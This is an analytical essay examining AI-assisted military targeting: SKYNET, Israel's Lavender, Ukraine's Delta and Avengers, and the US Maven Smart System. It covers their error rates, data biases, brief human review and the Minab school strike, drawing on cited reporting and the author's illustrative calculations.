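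Martin Robbins replied in The Guardian that nobody had shown whether or how the agency's scores had influenced the choice of targets. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* describes the exchange and says the United States is unlikely to have selected targets by score alone. It says phone analysis was probably one of several sources that analysts and commanders used.

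The slides support Robbins on this point. According to the companion presentation, once the software flagged a phone, analysts looked for its usual routes and meeting places, retrieved the other phones present at those places and times, checked for shared contacts and handsets, and compared the results with known suspects. A "human in the loop" evaluated the travel reports and set priorities. The procedure was a way to develop leads and included no step that authorised an attack.

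The dates also make it hard to attribute thousands of deaths to SKYNET. The total includes deaths from 2004 onward, but the results in the courier slides from June 2012 are labelled preliminary, and a sample travel report in the companion presentation covers November 2011. Unless an earlier version was already in use, SKYNET can't explain the deaths in most of those years.

The scores are still a reason for concern. Michael Hayden, a former director of the NSA, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata", and other documents from Snowden indicate that the United States often identified drone targets partly through phone records. The checks in the companion presentation relied mostly on the same phone records as the score, so they were far from independent of it. An innocent man who travelled like a courier could well share meeting places and contacts with militants too.

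Just Security argues that even a correct finding that somebody belongs to a suspect network may not make that person a lawful target. Under the laws of war, a civilian loses protection mainly by taking a direct part in the fighting, but metadata mostly shows whom people know and where they go. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires armies to presume that a person is a civilian in cases of doubt. The Pentagon's law of war manual, as it stood in 2016, denied that this legal presumption existed.

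Bilal Abdul Kareem, a journalist from New York, sued the United States government in a case that might have revealed more about how it chose targets. His lawyer called it an assassination case. A judge dismissed the suit after the government argued that disclosure would expose state secrets, according to SPYSCAPE's *SKYNET*. The NSA did not answer the site's questions about whether it still used SKYNET or a successor.

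### Lavender in Gaza

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. He had spoken to six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas attack of October 2023. In *Israel Is Using AI to Direct Its Bombing Terror Campaign*, Abraham writes that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks of the war.

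Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, according to Fortune's (2024) account of the investigation. Human Rights Watch (2024) found technical evidence for a system of this kind. In a February 2023 presentation, the head of data science and AI at Unit 8200, the Israeli signals intelligence service, described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the unit had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch believes that this tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology.

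The presentation describes a method called positive-unlabelled learning. It starts with a list of people the army already believes are militants and a much larger group it has not classified. For example, if the army has identified a quarter of all militants, and 20 percent of the people with a certain pattern of behaviour are on its list, the method estimates that 80 percent of the people with that pattern are militants (0.20 ÷ 0.25).

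That calculation works only if the listed militants are a random sample of all militants. An army is more likely to know about militants who use phones carelessly or belong to groups it already watches. People who resemble these militants will then score too high, and careful militants will score too low. Human Rights Watch says the method relies largely on "unsubstantiated guesswork". That seems too harsh for a standard statistical technique, but its assumption is very hard to check in Gaza.

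A 2021 book by Unit 8200's commander describes a "target machine" much like Lavender. Its examples of possible grounds for suspicion include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly changing phones or addresses. Lavender itself may have used different features. People who have lost their homes in a war also change phones and addresses.

The labels used to train Lavender were also doubtful. According to GZERO Media's *Israel's Lavender*, a source who worked with the training team said some of the data came from employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. Software trained on such examples may flag people for having the habits of a civil servant.

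### The 10 percent error rate and the 20-second check

The officers said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 percent of cases. According to the investigation, this figure came from a manual check of several hundred names the system had selected, so it measures precision. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the full list had no militant role, or only a loose connection to a militant group.

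Gaza had about 2.2 million people, so 3,700 wrong names correspond to a false-alarm rate of about 0.17 percent, almost the same as for SKYNET's seven-courier forest. Lavender's list was far more precise because militants were much more common in Gaza than al-Qaeda couriers in Pakistan.

Even the 10 percent figure is uncertain, because reviewers may have counted ministry employees as militants and marked those names as correct. The rate also applies only to the threshold used during the check, and Human Rights Watch reports that officers set the threshold. If they lowered it and added 10,000 people, half of them wrongly, the error rate for the whole list would rise to about 19 percent, but officers who remembered the original check might still use 10 percent.

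According to the investigation quoted in Longreads' *Lavender* (2024), officers early in the war did not have to examine why the software had chosen a person or look at the underlying intelligence. One source said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. That check could catch a phone that had passed from a militant to his wife, but it could not distinguish a militant from a policeman or a male relative.

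At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each name would occupy about 220 officers for a month. That is a substantial demand on an intelligence service at war, but probably a feasible one, so the short review was at least partly a choice. Common Dreams relays an officer's defence of accepting the errors, which was that there was no time in wartime to investigate every junior militant thoroughly.

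A separate tool, which the army called "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when the phone of a person on the target list reached a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army used a tool with this function, but did not confirm any other technical details. The tool added another possible source of error, because someone else may have the phone. Because the place was often the family home, a mistake about one person could also kill a whole family.

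### What the Israeli military denies

The army rejects most of this account in a statement printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It denies using AI to identify terrorists or to predict whether somebody is one. It says analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition, and officers must assess the expected civilian harm separately for each strike.

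The two accounts may disagree partly because the statement describes what the army's directives require, while the officers described what they did in the first weeks of the war. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the accounts, also reports Israeli academics' view that such tools only prepare material for a later human review. That could be true of the written procedure even if some reviews took 20 seconds.

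The denial that the army uses AI to predict who is a terrorist is harder to accept, because Unit 8200's head of data science had described software for that purpose 14 months earlier. Israel might have stopped using it, or kept its scores in a system separate from the database, but the statement includes neither explanation.

The evidence that Israel built software to score people as suspected militants is fairly strong. The figures for error and review time come from anonymous officers in a single investigation, although those officers had direct experience and gave specific accounts. The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, concluded in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems, but it thought the available evidence pointed to a greater concern with speed than with accuracy. Human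 Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army had used the tools, so the number of deaths that followed from a wrong score is unknown.

### Counting phones to find out who has left

Israel also used phone records to estimate how many civilians remained in an area. After the army ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023, officers showed journalists a map that divided the territory into 620 blocks. Each block's colour showed how many of its residents had left, based on the locations of more than a million phones. The officers said the map helped them decide what the army could do in a block and which weapons it would use.

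Phone counts are unreliable because a phone can disappear from the network while its owner stays at home. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, its only power station had stopped working, and bombing had damaged the phone network. Suppose 60 percent of a block's residents have left and half of the remaining phones have no charge. Only 20 percent of the original phones are visible, so a simple count would suggest that 80 percent of the residents have gone, and the map would show half as many people as remain.

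Officers could correct for this if they knew what share of the phones had failed in each block, but that share would change with every power cut or damaged mast. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the army had apparently published by mistake in the source code of its evacuation website. The data covered the same 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm exactly how the army had used the data. If the map's starting populations came from these figures, some of the estimates would have been wrong even before phones started losing power.

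## Ukraine's Delta system and automated analysis of drone video

Ukraine is the largest known case of wartime video overload outside the United States. OCHI, a non-profit Ukrainian system, gathers video from more than 15,000 drone crews. Its founder told Reuters in December 2024 that it had collected two million hours of video since 2022 (RNZ, 2024). That averages nearly 2,000 hours a day, about twice what American Predator and Reaper drones sent in 2010.

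A pilot watches most of this video live, so unwatched footage is less of a problem than it was for the US Air Force. But the pilot is usually looking for one thing, and a gun crew three kilometres away benefits only if somebody tells them what the video shows. The Ukrainian armed forces use a battlefield management system called Delta to pass that information on, and detection software called Avengers to mark vehicles in the video. The evidence that Delta has made Ukrainian attacks faster is fairly good, but there is much less evidence that automated detection has helped people notice targets they would otherwise have missed.

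### From a sighting to an attack

Delta began with volunteers who flew reconnaissance drones against Russian-backed forces in eastern Ukraine in 2014. They reported targets to the artillery through a chain of radio calls, and the target had often gone by the time a gun could fire. The volunteers built a shared digital map to solve this. Méheut and Konovalova (2026) write in *Ukraine's Most Potent Weapon* (*The New York Times*) that the army largely resisted the map for years. It spread after the full-scale Russian invasion of 2022 and became the military's standard system in the summer of 2025.

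Delta combines drone video, radio intercepts, satellite images and other reports. At an underground command post, Méheut and Konovalova watched live video in which software framed Russian equipment in green, Ukrainian forces in blue and cases where the two were hard to tell apart in orange. A red frame then marked a Russian soldier running along a tree line. A duty officer typed in the soldier's coordinates, and a diamond-shaped marker appeared on a map that every unit nearby could see. Within minutes, three attack drones were in the air. The first missed, so the officer sent the location and a video of the attack to drone teams from two other units.

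Each marker also has a history. An officer who clicked on a Russian howitzer could see when it was first sighted, which Ukrainian units had attacked it, and how many times. A newly arrived crew can therefore avoid wasting drones on a gun that is already wrecked.

The duty officer is the only person the reporters describe checking the sighting before the drones took off. American practice has more steps. Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works*, by an author who served with the American-led group assisting Ukraine, describes how an intelligence section validates a report, a headquarters ranks it and another office assigns a weapon. It argues that each handover takes time and can lose context. The Uruzgan strike supports that argument, but it also shows the purpose of the extra steps, because the lawyer who saw no hostile intent in the video worked at a headquarters that a unit with a shared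 map could bypass.

Ukraine has a partial substitute, because the pilot of an attack drone usually sees the target again on the way in and can break off. Civilians are also much rarer near the front line than on an Afghan road, so a sighting is more likely to be a real target. Mistaking one army's vehicles for the other's is probably a greater risk, since both use many of the same Soviet designs. A wrong marker would quickly reach every unit nearby.

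### Delta, Vezha, Avengers and OCHI

Delta is a collection of programs. Monitor is the map, Vezha streams drone video, and Target Hub shares targets between neighbouring units, according to Radio Svoboda's *Враг на ладони* (2026). Another program, Mission Control, helps units coordinate drone flights. CEPA's *The Heart of War* reports that crews improvised their own video streams earlier in the war.

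Avengers runs inside Vezha and analyses video from drones and fixed cameras. Like Maven's first detectors, it marks the video without hiding any of it. It matters most when nobody is watching a feed closely, because a coloured frame may then be the only reason anyone looks.

Daniel Driscoll, the US Army secretary, was probably exaggerating when he told the Senate in May 2026 that Delta joined every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. OCHI is a separate archive, and some units also use Kropyva, a battle management program that first became popular with the artillery. CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?* lists Kropyva among the three most-used combat systems. The Ukrainian military also uses Palantir software to analyse intelligence and plan operations, according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026).

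Nearly all the figures for these systems come from the people who run them.

| Reported figure | Date | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Two million hours of video in OCHI | December 2024 | OCHI's founder |
| 12,000 pieces of enemy equipment detected a week by Avengers | 2024 | Ministry of Defence |
| Over 100,000 drone video feeds analysed a month | August 2026 | Ministry of Defence |
| About 70% of targets detected in real time | August 2026 | Ministry of Defence |
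| Over 6,600 targets hit a day, as recorded in Delta | Undated | Ministry of Defence |

Ukraine's Ministry of Defence published the weekly count in *12 000 enemy targets are detected by the Ukrainian military weekly*. *Ukraine showcases battlefield technology at NATO Edge 24*, from NATO's communications agency (NCIA), repeats the figure without describing any test of it. At that rate Avengers would detect about 620,000 pieces of equipment a year, roughly one for every soldier Russia is thought to have in Ukraine. The count must therefore include many repeat sightings of the same vehicles.

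*Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports newer figures from the ministry, which Janes traces to a release of 10 August. They give the number of feeds and a detection rate of 70 percent, but neither can be converted into a new weekly count. The detection rate may not be new, since the ministry's undated *Enemy equipment detected in 2 seconds* gives the same rate for vehicles and equipment. The ministry cites an independent assessment of Delta in *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*, but that assessment covered cybersecurity.

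OCHI's total is probably out of date. *Ukraine is now the world's AI war lab* (Ritters, 2026) describes a portal that Ukraine opened to allies in March 2026, which also has "more than two million hours" of video and grows by over five terabytes every day. If an hour of compressed video is one gigabyte, five terabytes is 5,000 hours, and the archive would gain another two million hours in 400 days. Ritters may have applied OCHI's older figure to the government's portal.

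### Cheap drones, jamming and short-lived targets

An American Predator patrol needed up to 192 people, and the aircraft usually came back. Ukraine flies thousands of drones, many costing only a few hundred dollars, according to IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming*. Crews expect to lose these drones. Jamming can cut a drone's radio link and its live video, sometimes just as the drone gets close enough to show the target clearly.

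*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a sceptical assessment published by the Institute for the Study of War in June 2025, explains that Russia and Ukraine developed machine vision partly because of jamming. A drone with machine vision stores an image of the target and keeps steering towards it after losing its operator's signal. Unlike Avengers, which searches video for vehicles, this software usually takes over after a person has found the target.

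Targets also disappear quickly. A battalion chief of staff told Méheut and Konovalova that artillery once needed at least 20 minutes to fire after a unit reported an enemy position, and now needs three to five. If targets stay exposed for ten minutes on average and are equally likely to disappear at any moment, 67 percent would still be there after four minutes (*e*⁻⁰·⁴), but only 14 percent after 20 (*e*⁻²). Firing sooner could let the artillery hit almost five times as many targets even if no more were detected, so the number of targets hit is poor evidence of how well Avengers detects them.

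Ukrainian duty officers often sit in the same bunker as their commander and look at the same screens, so they can raise doubts directly instead of through a chat room. In the Uruzgan case, the analysts were in Florida and the ground commander could not see their video. Ukrainian officers can still be overloaded. The reporters saw one coordinating troops with a headset over each ear and a third around his neck.

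### Detection under camouflage

In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said that automatic targeting "allows us to capture less than half of the targets" because they are camouflaged (Livingstone, 2026, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*). He added that automatic targeting works well in massed offensives, where vehicles are not hidden, and that a human operator always commands the strike. This is one developer's estimate for his own kind of drone, not a published test result, but he has little reason to understate what the semi-autonomous drones he sells can do.

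Trees confuse the software and glinting puddles can look like vehicles, so operators have to check what the software has locked on to, according to CEPA's *Ukraine's AI Drones Hunt the Enemy*. Russian gun crews make detection harder by covering their guns with netting, branches and logs. A Ukrainian drone commander quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian AI drones claim 80% hit rate* found that a target had to be "highly distinguishable from the background" before the software could lock on.

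Other accounts are more optimistic. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* reports that software can recognise equipment despite camouflage and decoys that fool the eye, if developers keep supplying new data. This is plausible, especially with infrared cameras, which may detect a warm engine under a net. The founder of another Ukrainian company, The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20 to 80 percent with the company's software, which can follow a vehicle through shadows and tree cover. He called the result preliminary.

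Matviyuk and the founder of The Fourth Law could both be right, because tracking a target is much easier than finding it. The brigade's hit rate probably counts attacks on targets that a pilot had already seen, so a hidden howitzer that nobody attacks wouldn't lower it.

### Combat video as training data

Real combat video is valuable because training on unsuitable images can make software overconfident as well as inaccurate. Livingstone recounts that in 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 percent confidence. A general in charge of the service's intelligence work blamed the training data.

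Ukraine has started to trade access to its video for help with AI. In March 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, offered to let allies train models on millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models*. In August Britain became the first foreign partner in Avengers AI Labs, the ministry's training platform. Up to 12 British companies may train models there on five million frames, but the data must stay inside the platform, according to Mukhina's (2026) *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*. Hale's (2026) *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* reports that the firm Enabled Intelligence plans to use 500,000 hours of Ukrainian footage. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Takes Its Battlefield-Tested DELTA System Global* reports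 that Germany is due to be the first country to get access to Delta itself.

Five million frames is only 46 hours of continuous video at 30 frames a second. Frames taken a fraction of a second apart are nearly identical, so developers do better with a varied selection.

The original footage is also a biased sample, because drones fly where crews expect to find the enemy and when the weather allows. Guns that nobody has spotted cannot be labelled. Frag Out! Magazine reports that units compete for points by destroying targets, and that Delta is used to verify the results. This gives crews an incentive to record their successful attacks and to look for the targets that earn the most points.

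Suppose half of all Russian tanks stand in the open and half are under nets, and drone crews spot 80 percent of the exposed tanks and 20 percent of the hidden ones. The labelled footage will show four exposed tanks for every hidden one. A detector that finds 85 percent of exposed tanks and 10 percent of hidden ones will find 70 percent of the tanks in that footage (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.10), but only about 48 percent of all the tanks (0.5 × 0.85 + 0.5 × 0.10).

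These numbers are invented, but they show that the ministry's figure and Matviyuk's "less than half" could both be accurate. The ministry has not explained how it measured its 70 percent. More footage from the same crews would not correct the bias, since it would contain the same mixture of tanks. A British company may also struggle to find out what the data lacks, because it can use the data only inside a Ukrainian platform.

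### What people noticed because of the software

The best evidence of a benefit beyond speed is one story from the First Separate Assault Regiment, which Méheut and Konovalova visited. Delta combined the regiment's scattered sightings of Russian soldiers and equipment, which often meant nothing on their own, and revealed a hidden artillery crew. This changed what people noticed, but the change came from pooling reports, as in activity-based intelligence, and apparently not from a detector recognising a gun under a net. It is also a single success that soldiers remembered, and they may have forgotten times when a cluster of sightings led a drone to an empty field.

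At a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025, Ukrainian drone units destroyed much of the opposing force in simulation. A Ukrainian officer who took part said AI had helped to spot the vehicles quickly. This is again mostly evidence of speed, and the vehicles may well have been easier to see than those of an army that drones attack every day.

The ministry also claims that Avengers reduces the risk of mistakes from fatigue. It gives no data, but the claim is likely true, given the old British experiments in which people watching prison footage did worse in their second hour. The ministry could test the claim by giving two groups of officers the same recorded feeds, one with Avengers' frames and one without, and comparing how many targets each group found. The recordings would have to include hidden targets that Ukrainian forces had located by other means, such as radar that traces shells back to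 a gun. Neither the ministry nor the developers appear to have published such a test.

The ministry's AI centre has built SPECTR, an assistant that answers questions using Delta and other software. Commanders will soon be able to try it when planning attacks. If a commander asks where the enemy's guns are, SPECTR will have to select from the available reports. If it left out a gun, the commander would have to go back to the map to find it, whereas an officer using Avengers can look for missed vehicles in the rest of the picture.

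## The Maven Smart System in command centres, and the Minab school strike

The closest American equivalent of Delta is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir built for the Pentagon. It too combines many feeds on one map, and an officer can order a strike from the same screen. American forces used it to help strike more than 1,000 targets on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran. Missiles that were almost certainly American also hit a primary school in the city of Minab that day, killing more than 150 people, most of them children.

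An old database entry already listed the school site as a base, and the people who reviewed it apparently saw little that contradicted the entry. Software does not seem to have made the original mistake, but Maven probably helped the reviewers act on the entry faster. Some of them reportedly believed Maven would warn them if the entry was out of date.

### From a feed to a strike order

At Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, the Maven Smart System drew on 179 data sources in 2024. According to CSIS, if a drone films a missile launcher, one of Project Maven's detectors puts a yellow box around the launcher on the user's screen, and an analyst accepts or rejects the label. The launcher then appears on a map that also shows friendly forces and civilian populations. When an officer selects it, an algorithm proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could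 hit it. The officer can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike, order one to attack, and watch the result on another feed.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand.

When the military already knows about a building, the Maven Smart System only has to display an existing record, perhaps written many years earlier, and no detector has to find the target. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military leaders explain that a naval compound like the one in Minab would be a "deliberate target", chosen in advance. It would probably come from a list that the United States has compiled over decades, which Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine.

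The two kinds of target need different checks. An analyst who confirms the launcher has just looked at it, so the main risk is that the analyst has misidentified it. The main risk with a known compound is that it has changed since somebody last looked. It is unclear how prominently Maven shows the age of a record, and an officer who can't see the age may trust both markers equally.

Combining feeds should make contradictions easier to notice, such as a school's website that gives the address of a supposed barracks. But if a map label, a target folder and an intelligence summary all come from one database entry, they will agree even when the entry is wrong.

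### What language models add

Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, let Maven's users ask questions in ordinary language and get summaries of documents. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, told Katrina Manson that these models can also identify patterns over time in thousands of computer vision detections. He said they help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop possible responses.

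Sources differ on how close the models come to choosing targets. Albergotti writes that Claude, a model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents, and that language models are a long way from being able to make targeting decisions. Livingstone writes that Claude ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts legal justifications for strikes. If Livingstone is right, Claude's output affects the review even though people still approve every strike. Planners who are short of time will concentrate on the top of the list, and a lawyer who receives a draft justification starts from an argument for attacking.

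A summary is also a triage filter, because the reader sees only what the model included. Military Times' *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (2026) reports a court statement in which Stanley said that models in Maven process up to 6 million pages of text a day on the Pentagon's top-secret network. At a minute a page, 12,500 people would each need eight hours to read that much. The total presumably includes text that the models write themselves or process repeatedly, so not all of it is new intelligence, but people clearly can't check most of it.

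Stanley also credited Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, with helping American forces to strike 2,000 targets in the first four days of the war. CSIS says that Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language tools until then, which is hard to reconcile with Stanley's account, although both models may have been in use. Stanley had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because he was supporting the government's attempt to have a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres dismissed.

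The model inside Maven may well change again. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon remove restrictions on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then labelled the company a supply chain risk, and President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude within six months. A new model may leave different things out of its summaries, so tests of the old one would be of little use in predicting those omissions.

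### Claims about speed

CSIS calls the 1,000 targets of the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System, which implies an earlier limit of about 100 a day. An unnamed NGA official told Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. Together, these gains would raise the limit from about 100 targets a day to 5,000. That figure depends on one anonymous official's estimate of speed, and nobody has shown that American forces could properly examine that many targets in a day.

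Speeding up one part of the work also does not speed up the rest. Suppose a team spends 80 minutes finding a target, describing it and choosing a weapon, and 20 minutes checking that the target is lawful. If software makes the first part five times faster, the total falls from 100 minutes to 36, so the team can handle about 2.8 times as many targets. To handle five times as many, it would have to cut the check to four minutes.

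The Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven in 2023 and 2024 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. According to an assessment quoted by CSIS, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a cell with more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The 2003 cell handled time-critical targets, which forces must hit before they move or disappear, and was the most efficient in American history, according to the assessment.

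This is good evidence that the software saves a lot of labour. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because mistaking a school for a target in an exercise kills no one, and the quoted passage does not mention errors. Some of the 2,000 people were probably just moving data between systems, but others may have noticed things that didn't fit. An assessment of speed would count doing without either group as a saving.

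Figures for the Iran campaign vary too. Livingstone, citing *The Washington Post*, says Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, and cites a *Wall Street Journal* count of more than 3,000 targets hit in the first days. If many of these were fixed sites on an existing list, the software may only have retrieved and ranked them.

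### Spread in 2026

Nine days after the Minab strike, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a program of record, which gives it a formal place in the Pentagon's budget. The Pentagon requested $2.3 billion for Maven and a related battle management system for fiscal year 2027. Palantir says the number of Maven users has doubled every six months for more than two years. CSIS infers a total of roughly 80,000 users in 2026 from a reported 20,000 in May 2025.

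Maven is also becoming routine office software. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps extended access to all its commands, including the reserves, in October 2026. About 5,500 Marines had used Maven in a single month that summer, and the Corps now files its situation reports through it. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" systems for analysing data.

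NATO's command structure also uses Maven. Defence24's *Polish Armed Forces and artificial intelligence. MoD signs an agreement with Palantir* reports that Ukraine uses it to help intercept Russian attack drones. On 27 November 2026 Poland signed a five-year contract worth about $300 million, and its defence minister said it would be "stupid and wrong" not to use the system, according to Calea Europeană's *Ar fi stupid să nu-l folosim* (2026). Some European governments are trying to depend less on Palantir. The Dutch army wants a European alternative by 2028, and Poland is developing two systems of its own that might eventually replace Maven.

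When thousands of people work from one map, a correction can reach all of them at once. So can an uncorrected mistake.

### A school on former military land

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school in Minab stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, on land that had once been part of it. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite pictures, which Livingstone cites, found that a wall separating the school from the installation appeared between 2013 and 2016. By 2017 the school had its own entrances. A commercial satellite picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and markings for children's games, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. Anyone could also have found the school online, where it had a website and a presence going back years, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls'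 school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in May that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, according to Reuters (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). The neighbouring compound may well have been active, but the wall and the entrances make it hard to describe the school as part of a base in 2026. A school is also not a lawful target just because it is next to a base.

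Bloomberg's September 2026 report on the Pentagon's unreleased investigation gives the fullest account of what went wrong. It is based on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, and The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises it. American intelligence had classified the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility years before the strike. In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database, where the entry stayed the same.

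That database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and Congress's auditors had criticised long-standing deficiencies in 2020, according to The Decoder. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. A missing connection in an old database therefore kept the analyst's note from reviewers, although no algorithm had scored the note and nobody had decided to discard it.

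NDTV cites a *New York Times* report that targeting officials used satellite imagery that was seven years old and did not show the school. But the walls and the football pitch were already there in early 2019, seven years before the strike. Either the imagery was older than reported, or it did show the school and nobody recognised it. The second would be more troubling, because newer imagery alone might not have helped.

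### Reviews that kept confirming the entry

Senator Kaine's office published a letter to the defence secretary stating that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" after the analyst raised concerns in 2019. According to The New Indian Express, the proposed target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, lawyers and commanders, and confidence in its classification remained high throughout.

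Five reviews offer little more protection than one if all five groups rely on the same entry and the same old picture. If each review instead had an independent 50 percent chance of revealing the mistake, the mistake would go unnoticed only about 3 percent of the time. A lawyer who is told that a building is a naval facility can assess whether naval facilities are lawful targets, but usually has to trust that the building is one.

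According to Albergotti's sources, reviewers normally look over targets in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can have computer vision compare pictures from different dates if they notice an anomaly. This is another weakness, because someone has to suspect a change before the software is used to look for one. It is unclear whether anyone requested a comparison for Minab.

An optional procedure called target vetting checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official said it would be unthinkable to skip it on the first day of a new campaign, but The Decoder could not establish whether Central Command had used it. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on three sources, that senior officials had received repeated warnings to re-verify outdated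 intelligence. Common Dreams, citing the same report, says they bypassed the warnings out of "expediency".

They were in a hurry because negotiations with Iran had collapsed shortly before the attack, and the administration had ordered an overwhelming opening assault. Officials told Bloomberg that staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets in a matter of days. The most useful check for Minab would still have been fairly quick. If an analyst needed an hour to compare a target with a recent satellite picture and search for its address online, 28 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in three 12-hour shifts each. The list had taken decades to compile, so they could have started long before the negotiations failed.

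NPR's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) reports that Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth drastically scaled back the Pentagon office that Congress had created to prevent accidental attacks on civilians. Bloomberg reports that Central Command's own team for preventing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, and that nobody from the team reviewed the Minab site. One person could not realistically have checked every target, and even a team of ten, with at least 100 targets each, might have missed the school.

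### Whether Maven should have caught it

According to Hindustan Times's summary of a Bloomberg report, officials said some Central Command staff relied too much on AI by expecting Maven to flag dated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

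Both statements could be true. If Maven had no function for checking the age of intelligence, it did not malfunction, and staff were relying on a check that didn't exist. It would help to know what the Pentagon and Palantir had told them Maven would do, but the published accounts do not include this. Users might easily assume that a system that gathers well over a hundred sources on one screen also compares them. Experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, suggest that such misplaced trust is common.

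Former military officials told Albergotti in March that people were to blame. They believed intelligence staff had overlooked changes in satellite pictures and public information about the school, mistakes that AI would be unlikely to make. Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker, had no inside knowledge but also thought the school strike was almost certainly aimed at given coordinates and not caused by an AI malfunction.

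They are probably right about the original mistake, since the 2019 note failed to reach the database years before Maven helped plan this war. But Albergotti published six months before Bloomberg reported how staff had relied on Maven, and people can be at fault for trusting software too much. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first headed Project Maven, warned of becoming "overly reliant on machine outputs" and also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

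The claim that AI would have avoided the mistake assumes that somebody would have asked it to look for such errors. After the strike, Palantir added tools to Maven that re-examine the underlying intelligence for anything that would disqualify a target. Targeting experts have also suggested automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and that a check of this kind detects 90 percent of them but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It would flag about 59 targets, nine of them correctly. A small team could investigate all 59 in a day, so the check would be well worth running.

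One civilian site would remain among the 941 or so targets that passed. Reviewers would then have more reason to assume those targets were safe to attack, and might examine them less carefully.

### What is established, and how many people died

Satellite pictures and public records show where the school was, that it was separate from the compound and that it operated openly. Video shows that at least one American Tomahawk missile was fired at the cluster of buildings. Amnesty International (2026) reports that strikes across Iran began at 9.45 that morning, according to American officials, and that the provincial governor said the school was hit an hour later. A strike that early is consistent with a target chosen in advance.

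The United States very likely carried out the attack, but the administration has not formally accepted responsibility. The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cites two unnamed officials who said a preliminary military inquiry had concluded that the United States was responsible. Another official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. Airwars (2026) notes that by June the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guards base.

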